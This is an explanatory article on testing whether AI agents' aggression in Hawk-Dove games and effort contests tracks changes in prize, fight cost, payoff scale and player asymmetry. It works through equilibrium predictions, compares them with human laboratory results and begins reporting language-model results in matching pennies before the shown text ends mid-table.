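# Whether AI agents' aggression responds sensibly to changes in stakes and fight costs

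## What does it mean for an agent's aggression to respond to stakes and fight costs?

Researchers study aggression in AI agents by having two or more of them compete in a game for something each can gain by taking. An agent's aggression rate is the share of its decisions in which it attacks, seizes the thing or refuses to give way. Two agents might both attack in 60 percent of games, but when the experimenter makes fights much more costly and runs the games again, one attacks in 10 percent while the other still attacks in 60 percent. More games at the original payoffs would not have revealed this difference, because the agents differ only in how they respond when the payoffs change.

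An agent in real use will face similar conflicts over small and large prizes, with fights that do little harm and fights that are ruinous, so it matters how its aggression changes with stakes and fight costs. Single scores are still common. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier studies of language models in repeated games summarize a model with one cooperation rate, measured under one table of payoffs. The paper studies the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other although both would gain from cooperating. Its criticism applies equally to aggression, even though the prisoner's dilemma is not a fight over a prize. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) includes Chicken, in which two players head for a collision and each hopes the other will swerve, as a measure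 of a model's willingness to "escalate or concede as the risk of mutual loss grows", and keeps the game's default configuration. If that configuration has one fixed set of payoffs, the result measures the model's level of aggression but not how that level changes as the possible loss grows.

### Trained policies and prompted language models

These experiments use two different kinds of agent. One is a reinforcement-learning agent, which begins by acting more or less at random and adjusts its behaviour over very many steps towards whatever has brought it more reward. This training produces a policy, a rule that takes what the agent observes and gives a probability for each available action. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained such agents on a game called Gathering. Two players move about a grid collecting apples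 worth one point each. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a set number of time steps. The researchers measured aggressiveness as the number of beam firings divided by the time both players were in the game.

A language model usually receives a written description of the game and no training in it. In their prompts, Han and colleagues stated the four possible outcomes as penalties, named two options, listed the moves so far and told the model to keep its total penalty low. A program then extracted the model's choice from its reply.

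What it means to respond to a higher fight cost depends on the kind of agent. An agent trained in a game like Gathering learns about costs only through the rewards and losses it receives during training. If the experimenter freezes its policy and then raises the cost, the agent's observations may not change, so a steady aggression rate would not be surprising. For such agents, the sensible question is usually whether training under a higher cost produces a less aggressive policy. A language model reads the cost as a number in its prompt, so the question is whether the same model chooses differently when that number changes. People describe both as sensitivity to incentives, but success on one test is weak evidence of success on the other.

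Neither question requires the agent to reason like a person. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) notes that players in game theory don't have to be consciously rational, as long as they have a strategy.

### The Hawk-Dove game and its vocabulary

Game theory is the study of situations in which each player's outcome depends on what the others do as well. A payoff is a number representing how good an outcome is for a player. For a trained agent, the payoff is the reward it receives, and for a language model, it is whatever is specified in the prompt.

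The standard game for conflict over a resource is Hawk-Dove, also called Chicken. Two players want the same thing. Each either fights for it (Hawk) or gives way if the other fights (Dove). The prize, V, is what a player gains by taking the resource, and the fight cost, C, is what a player loses when a fight happens. Huang and Wu (2022), in *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchies*, give the usual payoffs, which come to one row for each way the game can end:

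| What the players do | Payoff to the first player | Payoff to the second player |
|---|---|---|
| Both play Hawk | (V − C)/2 | (V − C)/2 |
| The first plays Hawk, the second Dove | V | 0 |
| The first plays Dove, the second Hawk | 0 | V |
| Both play Dove | V/2 | V/2 |

With a prize (V) of 60 and a fight cost (C) of 100, two Hawks get −20 each, a Hawk facing a Dove gets 60 while the Dove gets 0, and two Doves get 30 each. The players' joint payoff is 60 unless both fight, in which case it is −40. Huang and Wu assume that C is larger than V. Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019) observe in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* that when C is smaller than V, the same table describes a prisoner's dilemma. An experimenter who lowers the fight cost below the prize therefore also changes the type of game.

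Papers interpret the payoff to two Hawks differently. The payoff table comes from *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976), which describes animals that "escalate" or "display". Two escalating animals fight until one retreats or is injured. Each has an even chance of winning V and an even chance of losing C through injury, so its average payoff is (V − C)/2. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, accordingly calls C the cost of losing the fight. In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025), by contrast, the fight lowers the value of the resource by C, and the two sides each get half of what remains. In Hall and colleagues' version, the winner gets the prize minus a cost of winning, and the loser bears a separate cost of losing. If the two players are equally likely to win, each player's average payoff is the standard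 one, with C equal to the sum of the two costs.

An agent that cares only about its average payoff should treat all these versions alike, but other agents might not. With the numbers above, the first version is a coin flip between gaining 60 and losing 100, while the second is a certain loss of 20. An agent that dislikes risk could well prefer the certain loss. A language model might also treat the two versions differently because the stories it reads are rather different.

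The payoff to two Doves varies too. A teaching page from the College of the Holy Cross subtracts 10 from each Dove's payoff for the effort of displaying, so with a prize of 50, two Doves average 15 each instead of 25. The table above omits this deduction.

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. At V = 60 and C = 100, the best response to a Hawk is Dove, since 0 beats −20, and the best response to a Dove is Hawk, since 60 beats 30. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. One player fighting while the other gives way is therefore an equilibrium, whichever player fights. An equilibrium strategy is a best response to the strategies it is paired with, but it can do badly against opponents that do not play the equilibrium.

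A player can also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with set probabilities, such as playing Hawk six times in ten. Hawk-Dove has a third equilibrium in which both players mix. Maynard Smith and Parker noted that a population can show a mixture either because every animal varies its behaviour or because some animals always play Hawk and others always play Dove. Likewise, an average attack rate of 60 percent across ten separately trained AI policies could mean that each policy attacks six times in ten, or that six always attack and four never do.

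Comparative statics, a term from economics, means comparing a game's equilibrium before and after one feature changes while the rest stays fixed. The difference is the predicted change in behaviour. The comparison doesn't show how players get from one equilibrium to the other, or how long it takes them. A theorist can change V alone, change C alone, or introduce an asymmetry, meaning a difference between the players in prize, fight cost or strength. The test that matters for the two agents at the start is whether their behaviour changes as comparative statics predicts.

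### Who pays for a fight, and when

In the literature on AI agents, "making fights more expensive" covers three changes that give an attacker quite different reasons to hold back.

In the Hawk-Dove table, the cost is damage that occurs only if both sides fight. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the prize undamaged, so how much the cost matters to an attacker depends on how likely the other side is to fight back. The collision cost in Chicken works the same way. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) gives models an ordinary game of Chicken and a second version with a larger collision cost.

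A charge for every attack differs from a fight cost because the attacker pays it even when the target gives way. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues gave their trained agents a beam for fining other players. The user loses one point, the value of one apple, when the beam hits and nothing when it misses. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the same two games and the same numbers, but describes the point as the cost of firing. Under that rule, an agent with poor aim would lose considerably more points.

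Then there is harm that falls on the victim. The agent hit by that same beam loses 50 points, fifty times what the attacker pays. Raising the fine from 50 to 100 would make attacks far more destructive and leave the attacker's own bill where it was. (These are also games about sharing and policing a common resource, and the beam is there for punishment; they are related to a fight over a prize without being one.)

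The table below shows the Hawk-Dove payoffs when the same C is included in each of the three ways. To keep the columns comparable, two Hawks are still equally likely to get the prize, and every entry is the payoff to the player named first.

| | Damage only if both fight | Price paid for every attack | Harm to the victim of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk against Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V/2 − C | V/2 − C |
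| Hawk against Dove | V | V − C | V |
| Dove against Hawk | 0 | 0 | −C |
| Dove against Dove | V/2 | V/2 | V/2 |

In the last column, a player loses C whenever the other player attacks, even if it gives way. In the middle column, the loss depends only on the player's own choice.

Authors do not always say which of these they mean. Leibo and colleagues use "conflict cost" for the number of time steps a tagged player spends out of the Gathering game. The tagged player misses apples during that time, while the player who fired loses nothing and has the apples to itself, so a higher "conflict cost" also makes a successful attack worth more. Since both players carry a beam, each also risks being removed. A reader who took the phrase to mean the C of the Hawk-Dove table would expect the wrong behavior from the agents.

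Grafen pointed out that the cost of losing a fight, C in the table, is the difference between how an animal fares if it backs down and how it fares if it fights and loses. An animal that has almost no prospects if it backs down therefore has almost nothing to lose by fighting, however bad the injuries. The experimenter sets this difference directly in a game written out as a table, but in a grid world like Gathering it depends on what else a player could be doing, including whether there are other apples to pick.

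### What a test can show

Once an experimenter has settled who bears the fight cost and when, they can measure an agent's aggression rate, change one payoff and measure again. The agent may respond in the predicted direction, like the one whose rate fell from 60 percent to 10, or it may not respond at all. It may also respond in the wrong direction, attacking more when the theory predicts less. Which direction is wrong depends on the game and the kind of cost, so the experimenter must work out the prediction before calling a rise in attacks after a rise in fight cost an error. Direction alone doesn't show how strongly an agent responds, since one that went from 60 percent to 55 would also have moved the right way. Measuring strength requires a response curve, which plots the aggression rate against several values of the prize, the fight cost or the asymmetry.

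Finally, an agent may respond to the size of the numbers even when the incentives have not changed. If every payoff in the table is multiplied by ten, the prize becomes 600 and the fight cost 1,000. Two Hawks now get −200 each, which is still worse than the 0 from giving way, and a Hawk facing a Dove gets 600, which is still better than the 300 from playing Dove. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number, or payoff rescaling, only changes the units, and Han and colleagues state that it alters no preference, best response or equilibrium.

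Invented figures show how the four results would look, with each agent starting at 60 percent:

| Result | V = 60, C = 100 | V = 60, C = 600 | V = 600, C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted direction | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| No response | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong direction | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Response to the size of the numbers | 60% | 10% | 20% |

The agent in the bottom row looks as sensible as the one in the top row in every column except the last. It may just be attacking less whenever the numbers it sees get bigger. It would get a perfect score on a test that raises only the fight cost.

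Papers use the word "stakes" for two different changes. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* has a "high stakes" version of Chicken in which only the collision cost goes up, which changes the incentives. Han and colleagues use higher stakes to mean that all payoffs go up together, which leaves the incentives the same.

An agent that responds to the rescaling in the bottom row may not be making a mistake. As Han and colleagues say, the prediction of no change holds for an agent that cares only about the stated payoffs and whose choices do not depend on how the numbers are written. A language model told to be cooperative, or given a story about criminals under interrogation, may be weighing something that does not grow tenfold when the payoffs do. People's choices also shift with the size of the stakes, and ten times the money need not be worth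 ten times as much to them. A response to rescaling therefore shows that the agent is not simply maximising the stated payoffs, but it does not by itself show what the agent is doing instead.

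## What should happen when the prize or the fight cost changes for both sides?

A larger prize gives both players in a Hawk-Dove game more reason to fight. It also means that each of them faces an opponent with more reason to fight, which is a reason to hold back. To find where the two pressures balance, suppose the other player plays Hawk with probability p. The average payoffs are then:

- Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V
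- Dove: (1 − p)V/2

Subtracting Dove's payoff from Hawk's leaves (V − pC)/2, the same expression that Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) derive in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*. If V is at least as large as C, this difference is positive for every p below 1, so both players should always play Hawk. If V is smaller than C, Hawk has the higher payoff when the opponent's probability of fighting, p, is below V/C, Dove has the higher payoff when p is above V/C, and the two payoffs are equal when p is exactly V/C. Two players who use the same strategy can therefore be in equilibrium only if each plays Hawk with probability V/C.

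With a prize of 4 and a fight cost of 10, that probability is 0.4. Doubling the prize or halving the fight cost raises it to 0.8.

| Prize (V) | Fight cost (C) | Probability of Hawk | Probability that both fight | Expected damage per encounter | Average payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
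| 4 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 16 | 12 |

The damage column multiplies the fight cost by the probability that both players fight. Huang and Wu note that this probability is V²/C², so the expected damage is V²/C. Raising the fight cost from 10 to 20 makes each fight twice as harmful but a quarter as frequent, so the expected damage halves. Raising the prize from 4 to 8 quadruples the expected damage and leaves each player with a lower average payoff.

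Raising the fight cost C reduces expected damage only when C is above the prize V. When C is below V, both players always fight, so the expected damage is C. With a prize of 4, raising the fight cost from 1 to 3 therefore triples the damage, while the aggression rate should stay at 100 percent. An experimenter who tests only fight costs between 1 and 3 and sees no change in aggression learns very little, because an agent that follows the incentives would behave the same as one that attacks out of habit.

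The predicted Hawk rate rises in a straight line with the prize until V = C, then stays flat. As the fight cost increases, the rate drops steeply at first and then levels off. With a prize of 4, raising the cost from 5 to 10 lowers the Hawk rate by 40 percentage points, while raising it from 20 to 25 lowers it by only 4. A small response to a large increase in cost may therefore be what the theory predicts.

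### Where the V/C prediction does not apply

At equilibrium, both players play Hawk with probability V/C, and each earns the same on average from Hawk and Dove, so neither gains by keeping to exactly that probability. It matters because any other probability would let the opponent gain by favoring one move.

A player who wants the highest average payoff against an opponent whose behaviour is fixed should make the same move every time instead of mixing. If the opponent plays Hawk 60 percent of the time whatever the payoffs, the best response at V = 4 and C = 10 is always Dove, because 60 percent is above V/C, which is 40 percent. At V = 8 the best response is always Hawk, because V/C is now 80 percent and 60 percent is below it. The player's aggression rate should therefore jump from 0 to 100 percent instead of climbing from 40 to 80. Anyone who tested an AI agent against a scripted opponent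 and compared its aggression rate with V/C would mark an ideal player wrong at both values of V.

The equilibria in which one player fights and the other gives way stay the same when the prize (V) or the fight cost (C) changes, as long as V is below C. In Huang and Wu's model, players who can recognise one another take these roles by rank. The higher-ranked player plays Hawk and the lower-ranked one plays Dove, so they never fight. Two AI agents that followed this convention would have a combined aggression rate of 50 percent at every fight cost above the prize. This constant rate would be consistent with equilibrium, but the average would hide the fact that one agent always plays Hawk and the other always plays Dove.

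The prediction also depends on who bears the fight cost. If the attacker bears C for every attack, the same subtraction leaves V/2 − C. The opponent's behaviour doesn't affect this difference, so a player should always attack when C is less than half the prize and never when it is more. If the victim bears C, the subtraction leaves V/2, so a player who cares only about its own payoff in a single encounter should attack every time, however much harm an attack does. (With repeated encounters the victim can retaliate, so the harm matters to the attacker.) With a prize of 4, raising C from 5 to 10 lowers the correct aggression rate from 80 to 40 percent under the standard payoffs. The rate stays at zero when the attacker bears C for every attack, and at 100 percent when only victims bear it.

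### Choosing how hard to fight

Hawk-Dove offers two actions, while in a contest each player chooses how much effort to put into winning, and neither gets the effort back. The version economists have studied most is the Tullock contest, in which a player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. In a raffle, for example, someone who buys 30 of the 40 tickets has a 75 percent chance of winning.

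Let each unit of effort cost c. This is a price that a player pays on its own effort whether it wins or loses, so it resembles the charge per attack more than the damage in a Hawk-Dove fight. If the players exert efforts x and y, the first one's average payoff is

Vx/(x + y) − cx

A little more effort is worth adding as long as the gain in expected prize exceeds its cost. At the best choice the two are equal:

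Vy/(x + y)² = c

When both players choose the same effort, y equals x and the left side becomes V/(4x), so equilibrium effort is V/(4c). With a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per unit, each player exerts 25 units of effort and spends 25. If the cost doubles to 2, each exerts 12.5 units and still spends 25.

Whether the higher fight cost has made the players less aggressive depends on how the experimenter measures aggression. Effort has halved, but outlay, meaning effort multiplied by its cost, has not changed. If both players spend 25 points, each has an even chance of winning whatever the unit cost of effort, c, so a change in c only changes how much effort a point buys. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) makes the same argument about a related game, in which people spend money or effort to prove their ability. Under the standard cost assumptions, harder tests change what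 people do but not what they spend. The paper also gives the share of the prize that N players together spend in a classic Tullock contest, (N − 1)/N, which is half for two players.

Spending stays constant only if both sides adjust their effort. If the opponent is a script that keeps exerting 25 units after the cost has doubled, the best reply is to exert about 10.4 units and spend about 20.7, so spending should fall.

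In an all-pay auction, the higher effort always wins, and both sides still bear the cost of their effort. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, places this auction and the Tullock contest on one scale, which measures how sharply a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. No fixed effort can be an equilibrium, because the opponent could win with slightly more. Two equal players choose at random, with every outlay between zero and V equally likely. An outlay of 30 for a prize of 100 then wins 30 percent of the time and breaks even on average, as does every other outlay in the range. The average outlay is half the prize, twice that of the Tullock contest, and it also does not depend on c.

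| Prize | Cost per unit of effort | Tullock: effort of each player | Tullock: outlay of each player | All-pay: average effort | All-pay: average outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 2 | 12.5 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 25 | 250 | 50 | 500 |

A player in an all-pay auction should randomise its bids, so one low or high bid is almost no evidence of an agent's aggression. The experimenter needs enough games to estimate the agent's average bid.

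### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

The last row of each table multiplies all payoffs by ten. The Hawk rate stays at 0.4 because V/C is the same, and contest effort stays at 25 because V/c is the same. Outlay rises tenfold only because each point is now worth a tenth as much relative to everything else in the game. If an experimenter multiplies the prize by ten but leaves the cost of effort unchanged, the incentives change and effort should rise tenfold.

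Adding a constant to every payoff is just as harmless. In their experiment, Oprea and colleagues added 3 to every entry in a Hawk-Dove table with a prize of 12 and a fight cost of 18. This raised the payoff when two Hawks met from −3 each to zero, so no entry in the table was negative. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) proves that among transformations that treat each player's payoffs separately, strategy by strategy, only those that multiply by a positive number and add a constant preserve the best responses in every game. Squaring all the payoffs or taking their logarithms would keep their order but could change the equilibrium.

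Theorists often use this freedom. Wu and Bayer (2025), in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, set the total prize in their contest to one, which expresses every fine and effort cost as a fraction of the prize. The results still apply to prizes of any size if the players behave as the model assumes.

Multiplying the prize and the fight cost by the same factor can still change the Hawk rate if players care about more than the stated payoffs. Suppose a player gets satisfaction from winning that is worth one point whatever the prize. With V = 4 and C = 10, the prize is effectively 5 and the equilibrium Hawk rate is 0.5. Multiplying both stated payoffs by ten lowers the rate to 0.41, because the satisfaction is still worth only one point. A risk-averse player may also change its Hawk rate, depending on how its risk aversion varies with the stakes.

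The player also has to choose without error, or at least with errors that do not depend on the size of the payoffs. Economists often model mistakes with quantal response equilibrium, in which players usually choose the better action and make a mistake less often the more payoff it loses them. The usual formula divides every payoff by a noise parameter before converting it to a probability, so multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as dividing the noise by ten. In the game with V = 4 and C = 10, players with a noise parameter of 5 would play Hawk about 48 percent of the time. With all payoffs multiplied by ten, they would play it about 43 percent of the time, which is closer to the error-free 40 percent. A careless but otherwise sensible agent should therefore respond somewhat to rescaling. If a language model shifts modestly towards equilibrium when an experiment rescales its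 payoffs, it could be making fewer mistakes rather than showing changed preferences.

The experimenter also has to rescale everything else. For example, players in a contest might receive a budget of 100 points for a prize of 100. If the prize becomes 1,000 and each unit of effort costs 10, the old budget buys only 10 units, so nobody can reach the equilibrium effort of 25.

### How people play these games

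Oprea and colleagues ran what is probably the cleanest laboratory test of the V/C prediction. Groups of students, usually twelve, played on computers in two-minute periods. They could switch between Hawk and Dove at any time and saw their payoffs change immediately. The buttons were labeled A and B, so nothing suggested a fight. In half of the periods, each student played against the average of everyone else in the group. In the other half, the software secretly split the group in two, and each student played only against the other side.

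With a prize of 12 and a fight cost of 18, the symmetric equilibrium is two-thirds Hawk. When students all played each other, they reached that rate within seconds and stayed near it. In the split groups, one side drifted towards Hawk and the other towards Dove, and by the end of a period the gap between their Hawk rates averaged 60 percentage points. They moved towards the equilibrium with settled roles even though it gave one side a payoff of 15 and the other 3. Benndorf, Martinez Martinez and Normann later compared single and separate populations in another continuous-time Hawk-Dove experiment and reported that their data largely confirmed the theory.

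The undivided groups matched the prediction only on average. At any moment, only about 60 percent of the students were using the better-paying action, but the others lost little because the two actions paid almost the same. Many individuals seem to have specialised, playing mostly Hawk or mostly Dove, while the group average stayed close to two-thirds. The setting was also unusually favourable to a match. In an earlier experiment by Friedman, which Oprea and colleagues describe, players made 10 to 16 choices in a row in each game, and the group came within one player of the mixed equilibrium in fewer than a third of cases.

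The main limitation here is that Oprea and colleagues used only one payoff table. They showed that people can find V/C at one prize and one fight cost, but not that people adjust to the new V/C when either number changes.

The better evidence on changes in the prize comes from contests. Sheremeta's 2018 review reports that total effort rises with the prize, and that most other comparative statics in contest theory also hold in the laboratory. His list covers the number of contestants, inequality between them and the role of luck, but not a change in everyone's cost of effort. The prediction of halved effort and constant outlay therefore lacks the support that the prize prediction has.

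People adjust their effort in the right direction but usually put in too much. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, collected 30 laboratory studies of Tullock contests between equal players. In 28 of them, people put in significantly more effort than equilibrium predicts. The median excess was 72 percent, and the range across those 28 studies was 10 to 256 percent. Part of the variation comes from the experimental design. For two players with a budget equal to the prize and a new opponent each round, his regression gives an expected excess of about 22 percent, or 30.5 units where equilibrium predicts 25.

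Players' budgets affect their effort in experiments, although in theory they should not if they are large enough to cover the equilibrium effort. In an experiment with four players, a prize of 120 and an equilibrium effort of 22.5, average effort was 29.3 when players had a budget of 60 and 21.0 when they had 40. Sheremeta attributes this to confused players picking numbers more or less at random from the available range, which a larger budget extends upwards. Chowdhury and Marini (2024) later reused data from 30 contest experiments in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* and described the relationship as an inverted U, in which larger budgets go with less overbidding beyond some point.

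Mistakes are not the whole explanation. Sheremeta also describes an experiment in which people competed for a prize of 120 over many rounds and then for a prize of zero. More than 40 percent still made an effort in the second case, although they knew that effort would cost them money and winning would earn them none. Those who spent more when the prize was zero had also tended to spend more when it was 120. These players' effort would rise with the prize, as it should, but it would start above zero. An experimenter can test an AI agent in a similar way by including a prize of zero, because any costly attack there must come from something other than the stated payoffs.

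Some predictions about direction fail too. In Wu and Bayer's contest, each team had a contestant and a manager, either of whom could push the team to cheat, and caught teams paid a fine. In theory, moving part of the fine from the contestant to the manager reduces cheating when fines are high and increases it when fines are low. The shift did reduce cheating under high fines, but it didn't increase cheating under low fines, even in two extra treatments with still lower fines. Large groups also usually beat small ones even where theory predicts that the small ones should win, according to Sheremeta's 2018 review. Both failed predictions run against common sense, and people may be following common sense in the cases where the theory succeeds. An agent could also match the simplest predictions, more fighting for a bigger prize and less when fights cost more, by following common sense.

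### Equilibrium or human play as the yardstick

Human play is a poor standard for judging the level of aggression in an AI agent's response curve. If people spend anywhere from 10 to 256 percent more than equilibrium, depending on the budget, the number of players and other details, almost any agent that spends too much will resemble some group of people. Human overbidding is also wasteful. In some of the studies that Sheremeta surveys, people lost money on average, and few users would want an agent to do that on their behalf. Human data are the right comparison when the agent's job is to predict or stand in for people, and they also help check whether a task is too confusing for anyone to respond to sensibly.

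Equilibrium is the better standard for judging the direction of an agent's response, because it gives a definite prediction for each change before the experiment. Its usefulness for judging the level of aggression depends on the game. In the Tullock contest with a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per unit, the best reply to an opponent who overspends at 30.5 is about 24.7, close to the equilibrium of 25, so an agent can safely play the equilibrium against people who do not. In Hawk-Dove, if the other player fights 45 percent of the time instead of the equilibrium 40, the best response is to give way every time, and an agent that does so will look far too timid compared with the equilibrium rate, V/C. For Hawk-Dove, the experimenter should therefore compute the best response to the opponents the agent actually met, and use V/C only for games in which both sides can adapt and neither has a settled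 role.

Equilibrium play is consistent with self-interest, but it is not always what an agent's designers want. Two agents that always play Dove share the whole prize without fighting, whereas two equilibrium players at V = 4 and C = 10 lose an average of 1.6 of the 4 points to fights. The Dove pair does better even though it doesn't respond to the payoffs, at least until one of them meets an opponent that is willing to fight.

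## What should change when the players are unequal, and do language models get it right?

Suppose A and B contest a prize of 4, and a fight costs A 10 but costs B 5. In the mixed equilibrium, A attacks twice as often as B, although most people would expect B to attack more often because B has less to fear from a fight.

This result comes from repeating the equal game's subtraction with each player's own fight cost. If B plays Hawk with probability q, A gains (4 − 10q)/2 by playing Hawk instead of Dove, which is zero when q is 0.4. If A plays Hawk with probability p, B gains (4 − 5p)/2, which is zero when p is 0.8. A player mixes only when both actions give it the same expected payoff, so for both to mix, B must play Hawk 40 percent of the time and A 80 percent. Each player's Hawk probability equals its opponent's prize divided by its opponent's fight cost, so its own payoffs don't affect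 it.

When both fight costs are 10, each player attacks 40 percent of the time and earns 1.2 on average. Halving B's cost doubles A's attack rate to 80 percent, while B's stays at 40 percent. A's average payoff stays at 1.2, but B's falls to 0.4 even though B's fight cost is lower.

Unequal strength has the same effect. *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (Grewal, Hall and colleagues, 2013) models strength as a better chance of winning. If the stronger player, A, wins 60 percent of fights against B and the loser bears the cost of 10, A's average payoff from a fight is −1.6 and B's is −4.4. In the mixed equilibrium, A attacks 31 percent of the time and B attacks 56 percent of the time.

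| Game (prize 4 and fight cost 10 unless stated) | A's Hawk probability | B's Hawk probability | Player that intuition expects to fight more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 0.40 | 0.40 | Neither |
| B's fight cost is 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | B |
| A's prize is 8 | 0.40 | 0.80 | A |
| A wins 60 percent of fights | 0.31 | 0.56 | A |
| B's fight cost is 3 | 0 | 1 | B |

In the bottom row, B's fight cost is below its prize, so B does better by attacking whatever A does, and A's best response is to give way. As B's fight cost falls from 10 towards 4, A's equilibrium attack rate rises from 40 percent towards 100, then drops to zero once the cost is below 4. An experimenter who compared only costs of 10 and 3 would see the intuitive pattern, in which A attacks less when B's cost is lower, and miss the rise in between.

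### Settled roles and risk dominance

The mixed equilibrium is unstable. If B attacks slightly more than 40 percent of the time, A's best response is to give way every time, and B's best response is then to attack every time. Grewal and colleagues cite a proof that unequal games of this kind have no evolutionarily stable mixed strategy, meaning no mixture that a population would keep when a few members play a different strategy. Two agents that keep adjusting to each other should therefore settle into roles, one attacking and the other giving way, as the students in the split groups of Oprea and colleagues mostly did.

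Either player can take the Hawk role in equilibrium, as long as both fight costs exceed the prize. Risk dominance, a criterion that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed, selects the equilibrium that is more costly to leave. For each equilibrium, one works out what each player would lose by switching alone and multiplies the two losses:

- If A attacks and B gives way, A would lose 2 by switching to Dove and B would lose 0.5 by switching to Hawk. The product is 1.
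- If B attacks and A gives way, B would lose 2 by switching to Dove and A would lose 3 by switching to Hawk. The product is 6.

The second product is larger, so risk dominance gives the Hawk role to B, the player with the lower fight cost. The answer is the same if each player, not knowing what the other will do, treats Hawk and Dove as equally likely. A should attack only if B's probability of playing Hawk is below 0.4, so at 0.5 A gives way, while B attacks because 0.5 is below B's threshold of 0.8. Whenever both pure equilibria exist, risk dominance gives the Hawk role to the player with the larger ratio of prize to fight cost. It therefore agrees with intuition where the mixed equilibrium contradicts it. It also has some support from human behaviour. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) cites experiments by Straub in which risk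 dominance helped to explain which equilibrium people reached in coordination games.

Repeated encounters can also end in peaceful sharing, which is never an equilibrium of the single game. Grewal and colleagues simulated pairs of animals that always fight at first and learn from the outcomes which is stronger. In each round, an animal moves towards Hawk if it expects to gain from a fight and towards Dove if it expects to lose, regardless of the opponent's prospects. With moderate fight costs, the stronger animal came to dominate. With higher costs and the same difference in strength, the pair ended up sharing, even though the stronger animal would still have gained from fights on average.

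Hall and colleagues later found nearly the reverse. Sharing was stable only when fight costs were low and the animals were similar in strength, and dominance was stable in most other cases. The earlier model assumes that an animal prefers to hold back when fights would hurt it. In the later model, a strategy must survive against rivals that might exploit it, which is closer to how trained agents interact when each maximises its own reward. For such agents, raising the fight cost could plausibly replace sharing with dominance.

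### An unequal contest

In a contest, theory and intuition are easier to reconcile. Take the Tullock contest with a prize of 100 again, but let A pay 1 per unit of effort and B pay 2. At the best choices x and y:

100y/(x + y)² = 1 and 100x/(x + y)² = 2

Dividing one equation by the other shows that A exerts twice as much effort as B. Substituting this back gives 22.2 units for A and 11.1 for B, compared with 25 each when both have a cost of 1. B's effort falls because each unit now costs B more. A's effort also falls, although A's own cost is unchanged. A now wins two-thirds of the time against a weaker rival, so A has less reason to press harder. If B's cost rises to 4, A's effort falls to 16 and B's to 4.

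Both players also spend less when their costs are unequal. Each spends 22.2 when the costs are 1 and 2, and 25 when the costs are equal, whatever their level. An agent whose own costs haven't changed is therefore following the theory if it spends less against a weaker rival.

### Changing one player's prize in matching pennies

The closest evidence on whether language models follow the counterintuitive prediction comes from matching pennies. Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right. Row does better when the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column does better when they do not. This is not a conflict game, because the players can't give way or get into a damaging fight. But as in the unequal Hawk-Dove game, each player's equilibrium mix depends only on the other's payoffs.

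Goeree and Holt had students play the game once for money. When all the better outcomes paid 80 cents and all the worse ones paid 40, 48 percent of Row players chose Top, close to the equilibrium of one half. The experimenters then raised Row's payoff for Top and Left to $3.20. Row's equilibrium probability stays at one half because Column's payoffs have not changed, but 96 percent chose Top. When they lowered that payoff to 44 cents instead, 8 percent chose Top. Column players seemed to anticipate Row's choices, choosing Right 84 percent of the time in the $3.20 game, where equilibrium predicts 87.5 percent. Economists call Row's response an own-payoff effect, meaning that players choose an action more often when it pays them more, even where equilibrium predicts no change. The effect weakens with practice but does not disappear. Goeree and Holt cite a similar game in which Row players still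 favoured Top after as many as 50 rounds.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave this game to six language models. Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Foster used the other three, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, through their developers' commercial services. The prompt described a one-time choice against "another participant", listed both players' earnings in dollars and labelled the actions with neutral letters. It did not mention randomising or tell the model to maximise its earnings. Each decision began a new conversation.

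Foster multiplied Row's prize for Top and Left by 2, 4 or 8. The game is symmetric when the multiplier is 2. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time at every multiplier, while Column plays Left with probability 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 respectively. The table shows the models' choices, in percent, when they reasoned in writing before answering. Each figure is based on 360 replies for the three commercial models and 1,440 for the open-weight ones.

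| | Top, multiplier 4 | Top, multiplier 8 | Left, multiplier 4 | Left, multiplier 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Goeree and Holt's students | – | 96 | – | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 19.4 | 16.7 |
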